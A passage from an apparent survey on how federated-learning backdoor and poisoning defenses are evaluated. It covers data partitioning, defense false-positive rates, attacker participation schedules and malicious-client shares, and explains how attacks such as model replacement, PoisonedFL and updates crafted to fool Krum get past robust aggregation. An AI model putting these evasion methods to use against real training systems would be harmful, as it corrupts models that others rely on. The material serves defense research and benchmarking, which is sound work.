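Li and colleagues chose artificial partitions for their benchmark because a tester can vary and measure their skew, whereas a real dataset comes with one fixed division, and good real datasets are hard to obtain. They accept that artificial partitions may not reflect real data. A defense paper can use both kinds, with Dirichlet partitions of CIFAR-10 at several values of α to find where the defense starts to fail, and FEMNIST divided by writer to check that the result isn't an artifact of the Dirichlet distribution.

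### The partition can change the verdict

Khan and colleagues compared the group and Dirichlet methods. They divided Fashion-MNIST among 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and used the trimmed mean to defend the model against the untargeted Stat-Opt attack. The table shows the accuracies they reported and the effective classes calculated from the formulas above.

| Partition | Effective classes | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
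|---|---|---|---|
| Groups, q = 0.1 (IID) | 10 | 89% | 84% |
| Dirichlet, α = 0.5 | 4.0 | 88% | 80% |
| Groups, q = 0.9 | 1.2 | 84% | 75% |
| Dirichlet, α = 0.1 | 1.8 | 86% | 59% |

On IID data, which about half of the surveyed papers used, the attack lowers accuracy by five points, and the trimmed mean looks like a decent defense. At the most skewed Dirichlet setting, the same attack lowers accuracy by 27 points, and a stronger attack lowers it to 51%.

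In the last two rows, the trimmed mean holds up much better under the group partition than under the Dirichlet partition, even though each client in the group partition is more skewed than a typical Dirichlet client. Skew within a client therefore can't explain the difference. Khan and colleagues attribute it to the similarity between clients. In the group method, every client has nine others with similar data, because the ten clients in its group draw from the same mixture. When they plotted the clients' class counts, the group method produced tight clusters, while the Dirichlet method produced a scatter, which makes a malicious update harder to distinguish.

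This is plausible but not fully established, because the two methods also differ in client size. Group clients all have about the same number of images, while the sizes of Khan and colleagues' Dirichlet clients vary widely. A run with the per-client Dirichlet form would separate the two explanations, since it scatters the class mixes but keeps the sizes equal. Khan and colleagues also argue that Dirichlet clients are more realistic, because their size histograms resemble those of real federated datasets. This resemblance supports the varying sizes more than the class mixes.

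The choice of partition method matters more for some defenses than for others. With the group method, FedRecover, which repairs a model after an attack, fell short of its attack-free accuracy by 7 points at q = 0.3 and 12.6 points at q = 0.7. With the Dirichlet method, it fell short by 8.2 points at α = 0.7 and 13.3 points at α = 0.3.

### Why filters throw out honest clients

Non-IID data make it harder to tell honest updates from malicious ones. If an honest client holds almost nothing but truck examples, its training pushes the model toward answering "truck", and its update points away from most of the others. A malicious client that plants a backdoor with "truck" as the target class pushes the model in a partly similar direction. The server receives only the updates, and if it limits how far they may differ from one another, a limit strict enough to stop the attacker also rejects the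 honest client. With IID data, honest updates lie close together, so a strict limit rejects few of them.

When Fang and colleagues raised q on MNIST, error rates rose under all the attacks they tested and also without an attack, except that results for their own attack on Krum fluctuated. They give the same explanation as Khan and colleagues.

For defenders, the useful figure is the false-positive rate, the share of honest clients that a defense flags as malicious. *FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026) reports this rate and gives results for the same defenses on both IID and skewed data. The experiments used 20 clients, four of them malicious, and every client took part in every round. The skewed data came from a Dirichlet partition with α = 0.5. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results, averaged over three backdoor attacks.

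| Defense | False positives, skewed | ASR, IID | ASR, skewed | Clean accuracy, IID | Clean accuracy, skewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (FedAvg) | – | 72.7% | 81.9% | 92.2% | 90.1% |
| FoolsGold | 38.2% | 0.5% | 25.9% | 91.0% | 86.3% |
| AlignIns | 41.5% | 0.3% | 60.7% | 91.0% | 87.6% |
| FLAME | 31.9% | 0.7% | 1.8% | 88.6% | 83.3% |
| Snowball | 87.6% | 0.6% | 5.1% | 87.1% | 54.9% |
| FedSurrogate | 7.5% | 0.4% | 1.8% | 91.2% | 87.7% |

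On IID data, all five defenses stop the backdoor almost completely, so a paper that tested only on IID data could recommend any of them. On skewed data, they fail in different ways. AlignIns, which compares the directions and signs of updates, flags two in five honest clients and still misses most of the attackers. FoolsGold, which gives less weight to clients whose updates resemble one another, also fails to stop much of the backdoor. FLAME still stops the backdoor, but its loss of clean accuracy relative to FedAvg grows from 3.6 to 6.8 points. Snowball, which combines clustering with a learned anomaly detector, rejects so many honest clients that the model becomes nearly useless.

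FedSurrogate does best in this test, which its developers, Abacha and colleagues, designed. It clusters clients using only the few layers where their updates differ most, then runs a second check that returns wrongly flagged clients to training. For clients that remain under suspicion, it replaces only those layers with the same layers from an honest client. Abacha and colleagues ran Snowball without its warm-up stage to stay within 100 rounds, so its row may understate its performance.

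Skew is not the only source of these false positives. FLAME's rate stays between 31.4% and 32.0% on all four datasets and under all three attacks, which suggests that the defense rejects a fixed number of clients regardless of the data. If a defense keeps a bare majority of 11 out of 20 clients, it rejects nine. Even if all four attackers are among those nine, the other five are honest, and five of 16 honest clients is 31%. Snowball's rate is equally constant and corresponds to rejecting 14 of the 16 honest clients. To show the effect of skew, a paper therefore also needs to report the false-positive rate from an IID run.

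The effect of skew also depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-100, AlignIns kept the ASR at 0.2% on both IID and skewed data. Abacha and colleagues suggest that the greater variety among honest updates made the tightly clustered malicious ones easier to isolate, the reverse of the usual explanation. The two explanations can both be true, because variety among honest clients hides an attacker who looks like a typical outlier while exposing several attackers whose updates are similar.

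Defenses can also flag benign updates in rounds without any malicious client. When Dao and colleagues measured this on FEMNIST, divided by writer, FLAME flagged 39.3% of the updates, DeepSight 25.6% and BackdoorIndicator 99.1%. Multi-Krum flagged 0%, but only because it is given the number of malicious updates in advance, and that number was zero.

### Whose data the attackers hold

A partition must also assign data to the malicious clients, which researchers do in different ways that they don't always report. In some tests, each attacker keeps its own share of the partitioned data, while in others all attackers train on one common dataset. Dao and colleagues found that a common dataset was used in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' work and in the papers that introduced Neurotoxin and Chameleon, two methods for making a backdoor last longer after the attack ends. They consider separate datasets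 more realistic for an attacker who has taken over existing clients.

Dao and colleagues ran Neurotoxin and Chameleon on CIFAR-10 with attackers that shared data and with attackers that had separate data, and the effectiveness of both methods depended on this choice. Neurotoxin confines the backdoor to weights that honest clients seldom change, and each attacker works out which weights those are. They suggest that attackers with different data pick different weights, so their combined backdoor spreads over more of the model and overlaps with parts that honest training rewrites, and the model forgets it sooner. They suggest that Chameleon's feature extractor varies among attackers in a similar way. They did not test these mechanisms separately. Whatever the mechanism, a durability result obtained with shared data may not carry over to attackers with separate data.

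Shared data should also change how defenses compare, because attackers who train on the same images send similar updates. This should help FoolsGold, which looks for that similarity, and hurt Krum, which picks the update with the closest neighbors. Fang and colleagues crafted malicious updates by hand and observed that Krum chose one of them more often when they were closer together.

The group method can distort results if malicious clients are chosen by number. Suppose a program numbers 100 clients group by group and marks the first 20 as malicious. The attackers then fill two of the ten groups, and the server loses most of its honest data for two classes. Any resulting drop in accuracy on those classes will look like an effect of the attack. Choosing the malicious clients at random, with a recorded seed, avoids this.

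### Slow devices and lost connections

Clients also differ in their hardware and connections. One phone may run the same network almost twice as fast as another device, and some updates never arrive. In most tests, however, every client trains for the same number of epochs and delivers its update on time.

Chen and colleagues built both differences into TFLlib, their testing framework. Each client gets a device score and a connection score between 0 and 1, drawn from a normal distribution centered on 0 and truncated to that range. Clients with higher device scores train for fewer local epochs, and clients with higher connection scores are more likely to lose their uploads. In their "practical" setting, they use a spread parameter of 0.1 for both scores and divide the data with a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.9. They don't say whether 0.1 is a variance or a standard deviation. The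 average score is about 0.25 if it is a variance and 0.08 if it is a standard deviation, so someone who guesses wrong could replicate the setting with about a third of the intended variation, or three times as much.

These differences can help attackers or defenders. Honest clients that stop early send shorter updates, so honest updates vary more and malicious ones are harder to detect. But an attacker who needs extra computing time to optimize a trigger may miss the deadline. Lost uploads can also invalidate a defense's settings. For example, Krum's guarantee covers three malicious updates among ten, but if two honest clients lose their connection, only eight updates remain and the guarantee no longer applies.

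Several backdoor attacks were weaker or less stable in Chen and colleagues' practical setting than in their ideal one. But they changed the label skew, the devices and the connections together, so we can't tell from their results how much each contributed. Since their label skew was mild, at about 5.3 effective classes for a ten-class dataset, it would be useful to run experiments that change one factor at a time.

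### What to publish

A reader can reconstruct a partition, and judge how hard it was for the defense, if the paper gives the following.

- The algorithm, including whether a Dirichlet draw is per client or per class, and what the code does when a class runs out.
- The parameter with its convention, such as "α = 0.5 for each of ten classes, about four effective classes".
- The random seed for the partition and for the choice of malicious clients. Hsu and colleagues averaged each setting over five different populations, which is a sensible minimum.
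- A histogram of client sizes, with any minimum or maximum size and whether the code redrew the partition to meet it.
- The attackers' data: separate or shared, how much, and whether it came out of the honest clients' supply.
- Any differences in local epochs, and the share of uploads lost.

A benchmark should also report how much clients differ from one another, because the number of effective classes describes one client at a time and does not reveal the nearly identical clients that the group method produces. *A Thorough Assessment of the Non-IID Data Impact in Federated Learning* (2025) uses the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for two clients with the same class mix and 1 for two clients with no class in common. A histogram of this distance over all pairs of clients would show the groups. It also works for shards and natural partitions, which have no α.

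The simplest safeguard is to publish the partition. For CIFAR-10, this is a list of 50,000 image numbers, each paired with a client number, in a file well under a megabyte. Every defense in the comparison should use this partition, and at least one additional run should use IID data so that readers can see how much the result depends on the skew.

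## How malicious clients enter training rounds

In the running example, the attacker controls 10 of 100 clients, but the server combines only the ten updates it receives each round. Some rounds contain no malicious update, and a few contain three or four. Testers therefore have to distinguish the malicious share, M/N, which is the fraction of all clients that are malicious, from realized participation, m_t, which is the number of malicious updates that enter round t.

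Only the updates that enter a round can change the model. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) argue in *Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?* that the sequence of malicious updates, rather than the attacker's share of the clients, determines how much poison the model receives. They reviewed 19 studies of backdoors planted by several cooperating clients and found that most report only the attacker's share.

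### The arithmetic of random sampling

If the server draws K of the N clients uniformly and without replacement, m_t follows the hypergeometric distribution:

P(m_t = j) = (M choose j) · (N − M choose K − j) / (N choose K)

Here "a choose b" is the number of ways to pick b items from a. The numerator is the number of samples that contain exactly j malicious clients, and the denominator is the number of possible samples. The mean is KM/N, which is one malicious update per round in the running example. The table gives the full distribution for N = 100 and K = 10, with either 10 or 20 malicious clients.

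| Malicious updates among the ten | M = 10 | M = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.0% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 40.8% | 26.8% |
| 2 | 20.2% | 31.8% |
| 3 | 5.2% | 20.9% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 8.4% |
| 5 or more | 0.07% | 2.5% |

With ten malicious clients, about 99 of the 300 rounds in the attack window include no attacker. Krum's guarantee covers at most three malicious updates in ten, so it does not apply in the two or three rounds that include four or more attackers. With 20 malicious clients, it does not apply in about 33 rounds (11%).

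At M = 20, at least half of the ten updates are malicious in about 2.5% of rounds, which is seven or eight rounds in 300. The median and FLAME both require an honest majority, so an experiment with an overall malicious share of 20% can still include rounds in which their guarantees do not hold. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) states that when malicious updates outnumber honest ones, no rule that uses only that round's updates can reliably tell them apart.

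Long training makes such a round almost inevitable. If each round independently has probability p of breaking a defense's condition, at least one of W rounds breaks it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^W, as Maric and Abbas (2026) show in *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning*. ("Byzantine" clients are those that may send anything.) For p = 2.5%, this probability is 92% after 100 rounds and more than 99.9% after 300.

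Sampling more clients per round shrinks this tail quickly. If the malicious share stays at 20% but the server draws K = 100 of N = 1,000 clients, the chance that at least half of the updates are malicious falls from one round in 40 to about one in a trillion. Rounds with at least 30% malicious updates also become rarer, falling from 32% of rounds when K = 10 to 0.8% when K = 100. These drops come from the larger sample rather than the larger population, since with K = 10 and N = 1,000, at least half of the updates are malicious in 3.2% of rounds, slightly more often than with N = 100.

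At the other extreme, the server samples a single client per round, so any malicious client it selects forms a majority for that round. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024) uses this case in a proof. If M of the N clients are malicious, the chance of selecting none of them in T rounds is (1 − M/N)^T. When 10% of clients are malicious, this chance drops below 1% after 44 rounds.

In some systems K is not fixed, because each client joins with some probability that depends on its battery or connection. If each of the 100 clients joins with probability 0.1 and 20 are malicious, attackers make up at least half of the participants in about 2.8% of rounds. This is close to the figure for a fixed K of ten, so the fixed-K model is good enough here. It would be less reliable where participation varies widely, as in the satellite networks that Maric and Abbas consider.

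Maric and Abbas stress that an attack does not necessarily succeed when the condition is broken. The outcome also depends on what the attackers send, how much the honest updates vary and the state of the model. But the guarantee does not cover those seven or eight rounds, so only an experiment can show what happens in them.

### Attack schedules

In many tests, the tester decides which rounds the attackers join instead of leaving m_t to chance. This is called forced participation, and there are several ways to do it. *Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020), which introduced edge-case attacks, used both forced and random schedules. The table is based mainly on the classification by Dao and colleagues.

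| Schedule | When malicious updates enter | Well-known uses |
|---|---|---|
| Single-shot | In one round, with scaled-up updates | Bagdasaryan and colleagues' best-known experiment; some tests of the distributed-pattern attack |
| Forced multi-shot | In every round of the attack window | Other tests of the distributed-pattern attack; Neurotoxin |
| Random multi-shot | Whenever the server draws a malicious client during the window | Dao and colleagues' main tests; Bagdasaryan and colleagues' repeated attack |
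| Fixed-frequency | One attacker every F rounds | Sun and colleagues; Wang and colleagues; IBA |

The names vary between papers. "Multi-shot" can mean either of the two middle rows, and Dao and colleagues use it for both. Wang and colleagues call random multi-shot "fixed-pool", and so does *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2025). *Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning* (2025) uses "random" and "persistent" for the corresponding pair. A paper should therefore say in plain words who decides when an attacker takes part.

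A fixed attack frequency can be converted into a malicious share. Sun and colleagues scheduled one attack every F = N/(KM) rounds, which gives the same average number of attackers per round as random sampling. Wang and colleagues tested defenses with one attack every ten rounds. On CIFAR-10, with 10 of 200 clients sampled per round, this corresponds to two malicious clients, or 1%. On EMNIST, with 30 of 3,383 clients sampled per round, it corresponds to about 11 malicious clients, or 0.33%, a third of the share on CIFAR-10.

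With the averages matched, Sun and colleagues found that random and fixed-frequency attacks behaved similarly, with the fixed schedule slightly stronger. The fixed schedule may be stronger because, at a malicious share of 3.3% and K = 30, it puts one attacker in every round, while random sampling leaves about 36% of rounds without any. Rounds with two or three attackers don't make up for this, because attackers in the same round split a single boosted update.

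Researchers also use a fixed schedule for convenience. *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) acknowledges that the number of malicious clients in a round actually follows a hypergeometric distribution, but argues for a fixed frequency because results vary less and methods are easier to compare. With random sampling, one malicious client in 100 and K = 10, the attacker appears every ten rounds on average, but about 4% of the gaps last more than 30 rounds, and a backdoor can fade in that time.

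Testers can get most of this benefit without an artificial schedule by drawing the clients for every round at random once, then reusing that list for every defense. Every defense then faces the same malicious clients in each round. Repeating the comparison with several lists shows how much the result depends on the draw.

### A ranking that reverses

Dao and colleagues tested the same fixed-pattern trigger on CIFAR-10 under two schedules. In the random multi-shot test, malicious clients trained on poisoned data whenever the server selected them. In the single-shot test, they took part in one round and scaled up their updates to replace the shared model. These are the attack success rates, so lower is better for the defense.

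| Rule | Random multi-shot | Single-shot |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg (no defense) | 58.2% | 99.4% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 75.8% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 0.8% |
| Median | 59.5% | 49.8% |
| RFA | 81.0% | 23.3% |
| Norm clipping | 48.9% | 0.0% |
| RLR | 11.3% | 0.0% |
| FoolsGold | 86.5% | 100.0% |

Krum is the best of the seven defenses against the multi-shot attack but the second worst against the single-shot attack. The trimmed mean stops the single-shot backdoor almost completely but is worse than no defense against the multi-shot attack. A paper that tested only one of these attacks could report correct numbers and still recommend a defense that does poorly against the other, or dismiss one that does well.

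The trimmed mean discards the extreme values of each weight. In the multi-shot test, each attacker poisons only 20 of every 64 images and sends its update at normal size, so its values mostly fall within the range of honest clients' values and survive the trimming. Poisoned updates arrive in about two-thirds of the rounds, and the backdoor builds up. In the single-shot test, scaling pushes the attackers' values to the extremes, where the trimmed mean removes them, and the attackers get no second round. Norm clipping also works better against scaled updates, because it shrinks updates with large norms.

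Krum keeps a single update instead of averaging several, so any malicious update it selects takes effect undiluted. Wang and colleagues point out that this gives the attacker model replacement without extra effort. In the multi-shot test, there are usually one or two malicious updates and eight or nine honest ones, and Krum mostly selects an honest one. For the single-shot failure, Dao and colleagues suggest that the scaled updates lie far from the honest ones but close to one another, so Krum wrongly treats them as the most central updates.

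Krum can select a scaled update only if several attackers share the round. With K = 10 and f, the assumed number of malicious updates, set to 3, Krum compares each update with its five nearest neighbors. A lone scaled update is far from all five, so Krum doesn't select it. Six scaled updates in a tight group have only one another as nearest neighbors, so Krum can select one of them. If the server sets f to the true number of malicious updates, a group of five is enough. At a malicious share of 10%, random sampling puts five or more attackers together in about one of every 1,500 rounds.

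Dao and colleagues write that all malicious clients participate in only one round, but they don't say how many take part in the same round. If five or more did, the trimmed mean could not have discarded all their values, and its 0.8% would be hard to explain unless the backdoor had faded before the measurement. The mechanism for Krum is plausible, but the published details are not enough to confirm it.

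The reversal may not be due to the schedule alone, because the tests also differ in scaling. Separating the two effects would require a run with unscaled updates in a single round, or scaled updates in many. On FEMNIST, only the trimmed mean changes, from 85.6% to 0.5%, while Krum stops the fixed trigger under both schedules, at 0.2% and 0.6%.

Krum's good multi-shot result also depends on attackers not trying to fool it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed in 2018 that an attacker who knows the server uses Krum can train a backdoored model that stays close to the current shared model, and submit it unscaled from every client it controls. Honest updates, by contrast, scatter widely around the shared model. In a round of 1,000 participants, a tiny fraction of attackers was enough to make Krum very likely to pick one of their submissions. Wang and colleagues found that Krum strengthened the backdoor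 when they attacked once every ten rounds with updates held close to the shared model.

### The dispute over forced participation

Chen and colleagues argue that forcing malicious clients into training rounds greatly exaggerates what an attacker can do, because in practice the server chooses clients at random. They want tests to choose malicious clients the same way, with 1% to 10% of clients malicious. They support their case with two calculations, both of which need correcting.

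In the first, the server samples 10 of 100 clients, and the attacker wants at least four malicious clients in a round with 99% probability. Chen and colleagues conclude that the attacker must compromise at least 71 clients. That figure matches the binomial approximation, which treats the ten places as independent draws, while exact sampling without replacement gives 69. Requiring four malicious clients changes the result far more than the approximation does. The distributed-pattern attack loses strength when its attackers aren't sampled in the same round, but most backdoor attacks can make progress with one malicious update in a round. The attacker needs only 36 compromised clients to get at least one into a round with 99% probability.

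The other calculation is for an attack lasting five consecutive rounds. With a tenth of the clients sampled each round, Chen and colleagues put the chance at 0.1⁵, or 0.001%, and call it almost impossible. This is the chance that the server picks one particular client five times in a row, but an attacker with ten clients can use any of them in each round. The chance that at least one of the ten is picked in each of five given rounds is 0.67⁵, or about 13%, and a window of 300 rounds contains about 13 runs of five or more rounds in which this happens.

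Their conclusion is better supported than these figures, at least for phones. Sun and colleagues expect a server with ten million phones to sample 100 to 1,000 per round. To have at least one compromised phone in 99% of rounds, an attacker would need to compromise about 450,000 phones if the server samples 100, and about 46,000 if it samples 1,000. *Mingling with the Good* states that its persistent attack assumes enough compromised clients for this. Getting several malicious clients into each round would require compromising even more. One study in the review by Lian and colleagues put four attackers among the ten participants. If 10% of 100 clients were malicious, a random sample of ten would include four or more of them about once in 120 rounds.

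Chen and colleagues report no experiment that isolates participation. Their "ideal" and "practical" settings differ in data, devices and connections, and they describe the same random sampling of attackers throughout. Sun and colleagues made a more direct comparison and found little difference once the average number of attackers was equal. This suggests that a forced schedule overstates the threat mainly because it delivers more malicious updates than the stated share would, and only slightly because it delivers them regularly.

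Random sampling doesn't make attackers harmless either. In *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (2022), the attacker took part in 100 randomly chosen rounds of the first 500 on CIFAR-10, without knowing in advance which ones. With non-IID data, the baseline attack kept a backdoor accuracy of only 25% after those 500 rounds, but an attack that anticipates other clients' updates kept about 65%. Wang and colleagues lowered the attack frequency to as little as one round in 100. The model learned the backdoor more slowly but still learned it when training ran long enough.

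There are also good reasons to keep forced participation as a worst-case test. In cross-silo learning, it is simply realistic: every organization takes part in every round, so m_t equals M. In cross-device learning, the server may intend to sample uniformly, but the attacker can influence who is available. Malicious devices can stay charged and connected while honest ones drop out. If malicious clients participate with probability p_B and honest ones with p_H, Maric and Abbas give the expected malicious fraction among participants as

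M·p_B / (M·p_B + (N − M)·p_H)

If attackers control 10% of clients and are three times as available as honest clients, they make up 25% of the participants. They can also wait for rounds in which few honest clients show up. Calculations based on uniform sampling don't account for this.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues add an argument from computer security, where a vulnerability is dangerous even if an attacker can't exploit it every time. Deployed models often keep training after they converge, so an attacker who fails to enter one round has many more chances. A test that forces the attacker into a round shows what happens when they get in, without simulating thousands of rounds.

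However, a forced schedule is not always the hardest to defend against. FoolsGold, which looks for similar updates, should do best when several attackers take part in the same round. The ASR under FoolsGold was 25.9% in Abacha and colleagues' test on skewed CIFAR-10 data, where all four attackers took part in every round. It was 86.5% in Dao and colleagues' random multi-shot test, where two or more attackers meet in only 26% of rounds. This difference is consistent with FoolsGold's design, though the two tests also differ in other ways.

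A defense paper should therefore run random sampling to estimate the risk at a stated malicious share, and at least one forced schedule to test rounds that random sampling rarely produces. For the forced run, it should report how often random sampling would put that many attackers in a round. For both runs, it should report m_t for every round and any scaling of the updates, because readers can't work these out from the malicious share alone.

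## Sensitivity to the malicious share and to population size

The running example has a malicious share of 10%, but it could as easily have been 1% or 30%, and recent papers vary about this much. *Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning* (Kim, Cai and colleagues, 2026) makes four of 20 clients malicious. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) starts at six of 20 and goes up to ten. *BackDFL* (Bouchiha, Blanc and Han, 2026) benchmarks decentralized federated learning, in which clients exchange models with their neighbors in a network instead of using a server. Two other papers are mainly about untargeted poisoning. *When Clients Are Orchestrated* (Shaaban, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) coordinates the malicious clients from a hidden server, and *Model Poisoning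 Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024) adds fake clients to a population of genuine ones.

| Paper | Clients | Taking part per round | Main malicious share | Other shares tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dao and colleagues, running example | 100 | 10 | 10% | – |
| Bouchiha and colleagues | 20 | All | 15% | Up to 50% |
| Xie and colleagues | 1,200 genuine, 240 fake | 10% | 16.7% | Down to 1% |
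| Kim and colleagues | 20 | All | 20% | – |
| Khan and colleagues, StackOverflow | 342,477 | 50 | 20% | Lower shares |
| Zhang and colleagues | 20 | All | 30% | 40%, 50% |
| Shaaban and colleagues | 40 to 300 | All | None | 5% to 45% |

One client in a population of 20 is 5% of the total, so three of these set-ups cannot represent an attacker who controls 1% of clients. The commonly used malicious share of 20% is largely a convention. Khan and colleagues adopted it to keep their results comparable with earlier papers that used it.

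The share of clients that are malicious also doesn't determine how much of the training data is poisoned. Malicious clients make up 20% of clients in Kim and colleagues' tests, 15% in Bouchiha and colleagues' and 10% in the running example. They poison half of their data, a quarter of it and 20 of every 64 images, respectively. If all clients hold equal amounts of data, the attackers poison 10%, 3.8% and 3.1% of all training examples. The 15% and 10% attackers therefore poison nearly equal amounts, and the 20% attacker poisons about three times as much as either.

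### What an attacker can afford

If taking over one device costs an attacker c, controlling a share s of a population of N costs c·s·N, so readers can't work out the cost of an attack from a paper that states only the share. Ten percent is ten clients in the running example but 8,329 users in the Reddit population of Dao and colleagues' benchmark.

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues raised this objection in 2022, in *Back to the Drawing Board*. As Khan and colleagues summarize it, breaking into and modifying a large fraction of the clients in a real population costs too much to be practical. At the smaller shares an attacker can afford, attacks do less damage, and simple defenses with little overhead make federated learning highly robust.

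This argument is about compromised clients, genuine devices that the attacker has taken over. Fake clients are much cheaper. Xie and colleagues point out that an attacker can use Android emulators on a laptop to simulate phones and enroll them in training. A fake client has no access to real users' data or honest updates, but the server sends it the current model like any other client. To plant a backdoor without hurting clean accuracy, the attacker would also need training data for the main task, which is easy to collect for ordinary photographs and hard for hospital records.

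Fake clients enlarge the population, which changes the arithmetic. With G genuine and F fake clients, the malicious share is F/(G + F), so reaching a share s takes

F = s·G / (1 − s)

Xie and colleagues describe their main setting as 20% fake clients, but they calculate that percentage relative to the 1,200 genuine clients. Their 240 fake clients are 16.7% of the total of 1,440, and a 20% share of the total would take 300. Compromised and fake clients also need different simulations. To model compromised clients, a tester converts honest clients, which removes their honest data from training. To model fake clients, the tester adds clients and keeps all the honest data. Starting from 100 honest clients, a 20% malicious share means 80 honest and 20 compromised clients in the first case, and 100 honest and 25 fake clients in the second.

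The plausible malicious share depends on the deployment. In a federation of 20 hospitals, one dishonest member is 5% and three colluding members are 15%. In a federation of ten million phones, an attacker would have to compromise 100,000 devices to reach 1%, so a test of that threat needs shares well under 1%. Larger shares are plausible if the attacker can enroll fake clients, in which case the server's registration checks limit the share.

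### A test with 342,477 clients

Few of the defense papers that Khan and colleagues surveyed tested a cross-device setting, so few results show how defenses behave there. Khan and colleagues ran such a test at close to real scale, treating each of StackOverflow's 342,477 users as a client and sampling 50 per round for 1,500 rounds. Each sampled client trained an LSTM for one epoch. The server combined the updates by plain averaging, with no defense, and the attackers used Stat-Opt, the untargeted attack from the smaller experiments.

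The attack did serious harm when 20% of clients were malicious. Khan and colleagues give this as about 60,000 clients after rounding the population to 300,000; the exact figure is 68,495. The attack had no effect at low malicious shares, but the paper gives the limit first as 5% and a few lines later as 2%, a difference of more than 10,000 malicious clients.

The next table works out how often attackers would appear in this test if the server samples users uniformly.

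| Malicious share | Malicious users | Average per round of 50 | Rounds with none | Malicious updates in 1,500 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 34 | 0.005 | 99.5% | About 8 |
| 0.1% | 342 | 0.05 | 95% | 75 |
| 1% | 3,425 | 0.5 | 61% | 750 |
| 2% | 6,850 | 1 | 36% | 1,500 |
| 5% | 17,124 | 2.5 | 8% | 3,750 |
| 20% | 68,495 | 10 | Almost none | 15,000 |

The whole run allows 75,000 updates, so each user takes part 0.2 times on average. Most attackers never take part, and few do so more than once.

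Khan and colleagues found that plain averaging withstood one attack with one choice of server optimizer, which is too little evidence for their conclusion that it is robust at large scale. Blanchard and colleagues showed in 2017 that a single malicious update can move an average anywhere if its size is unlimited. The server in Khan and colleagues' test used Adam, which divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's updates and so limits how far one oversized update can move the model. This may account for part of the result, and repeating the test with an ordinary server step would show how much.

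In the 2022 paper, by contrast, attacks on plain averaging still had some effect at a malicious share of 0.01% on FEMNIST, CIFAR-10 and Purchase (a set of shopping records), according to Khan and colleagues. That share is hard to interpret on such small datasets. FEMNIST has about 3,500 writers, and 0.01% of them is about a third of a client. One CIFAR-10 client would be 0.01% of the population only if 10,000 clients split the 50,000 images, five each. The figure presumably describes how often an attacker appears, not the share of clients that are malicious. The findings of "some effect" at 0.01% and "no effect" below 2% come from different data and models, so neither refutes the other.

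Both findings concern untargeted attacks. A backdoor attacker only has to teach the model one extra association, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word-prediction backdoor worked with 0.01% of clients malicious. The StackOverflow result therefore doesn't establish a safe malicious share for backdoors.

### The same share under different attacks

According to Xie and colleagues, many earlier attacks needed large malicious shares because they choose a new direction in each round, and the directions partly cancel. Their attack, PoisonedFL, picks a random direction for each weight at the start and pushes the weight that way in every round. If the model stops moving as intended, which suggests that the server is filtering out the fake clients, they send smaller updates.

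On CIFAR-10, with the trimmed mean as the defense, the model misclassified 35% of test images without an attack. With 240 fake clients, an older attack by Fang and colleagues raised this to 50%, even though Xie and colleagues gave it access to every genuine update. PoisonedFL raised it to 90%, the error rate of random guessing among ten classes. With 60 fake clients (5% of the genuine population, 4.8% of the total), PoisonedFL still broke every defense tested except Multi-Krum and FLAME. Testing the trimmed mean with the older attack alone would greatly overestimate the share of malicious clients it can withstand.

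For backdoors, Bouchiha and colleagues report a similar spread with the malicious share fixed at 15%. On CIFAR-10, IBA, which generates its trigger with a separate network, exceeded 67% ASR against all 13 defenses. On MNIST, Multi-Krum and FLAME held A3FL's ASR to 11% or 12% at shares from 15% to 25%. Both defenses still kept ASR at about 20% on smartphone motion data with 40% of clients malicious, but they deteriorated sharply on traffic signs once the share passed 33%. The sweep over malicious shares covers only three light tasks and starts at 15%, a share at which every defense had already failed against IBA on CIFAR-10.

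In a decentralized network, each client also has its own local share, the fraction of its neighbors that are malicious. Bouchiha and colleagues' default network has 20 clients with ten neighbors each. If the three malicious clients are placed at random, an honest client has a 12% chance of having all three as neighbors, which gives it a local share of 30%. This would happen to about two of the 17 honest clients. The benchmark reports the highest ASR on any honest client, so a few neighborhoods with a high local share may determine the result.

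How attackers coordinate also affects the results. Shaaban and colleagues tested MUD-HoG, a defense that tracks each client's past updates, on Fashion-MNIST with 10% of 100 clients malicious. Accuracy stayed below 35% when one hidden server coordinated all the attackers, but recovered to nearly 75% when three independent servers each coordinated some of them.

A larger malicious share doesn't always help the attackers. Khan and colleagues designed an adaptive attack on FLDetector, which predicts each client's next update and flags clients that stray from the prediction. Their attackers keep their updates close to it. On CIFAR-10 with FedSGD, FLDetector caught every attacker at shares of 5% and 10% but missed about a third at 15% and 20%. With FedAvg, it missed all of them at 5% and two-thirds at 10% and above. A test at 10% alone would therefore show FLDetector catching all the attackers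 or only about a third of them, depending on the training algorithm.

### Why changing N alone is ambiguous

A paper's claim that a defense "scales to 1,000 clients" can describe several different experiments, because something else has to change along with N. If N rises to 1,000 in the running example (N = 100, K = 10, M = 10 and 500 images per client), the tester can keep either the number of attackers or their share fixed, and either the number of clients sampled or the sampling rate.

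| N | Kept the same | M | K | Malicious share | Malicious updates per round | Rounds with none | Turns per attacker in 300 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Starting point | 10 | 10 | 10% | 1 | 33% | 30 |
| 1,000 | M and K | 10 | 10 | 1% | 0.1 | 90% | 3 |
| 1,000 | M/N and K | 100 | 10 | 10% | 1 | 35% | 3 |
| 1,000 | M and K/N | 10 | 100 | 1% | 1 | 35% | 30 |
| 1,000 | M/N and K/N | 100 | 100 | 10% | 10 | Almost none | 30 |

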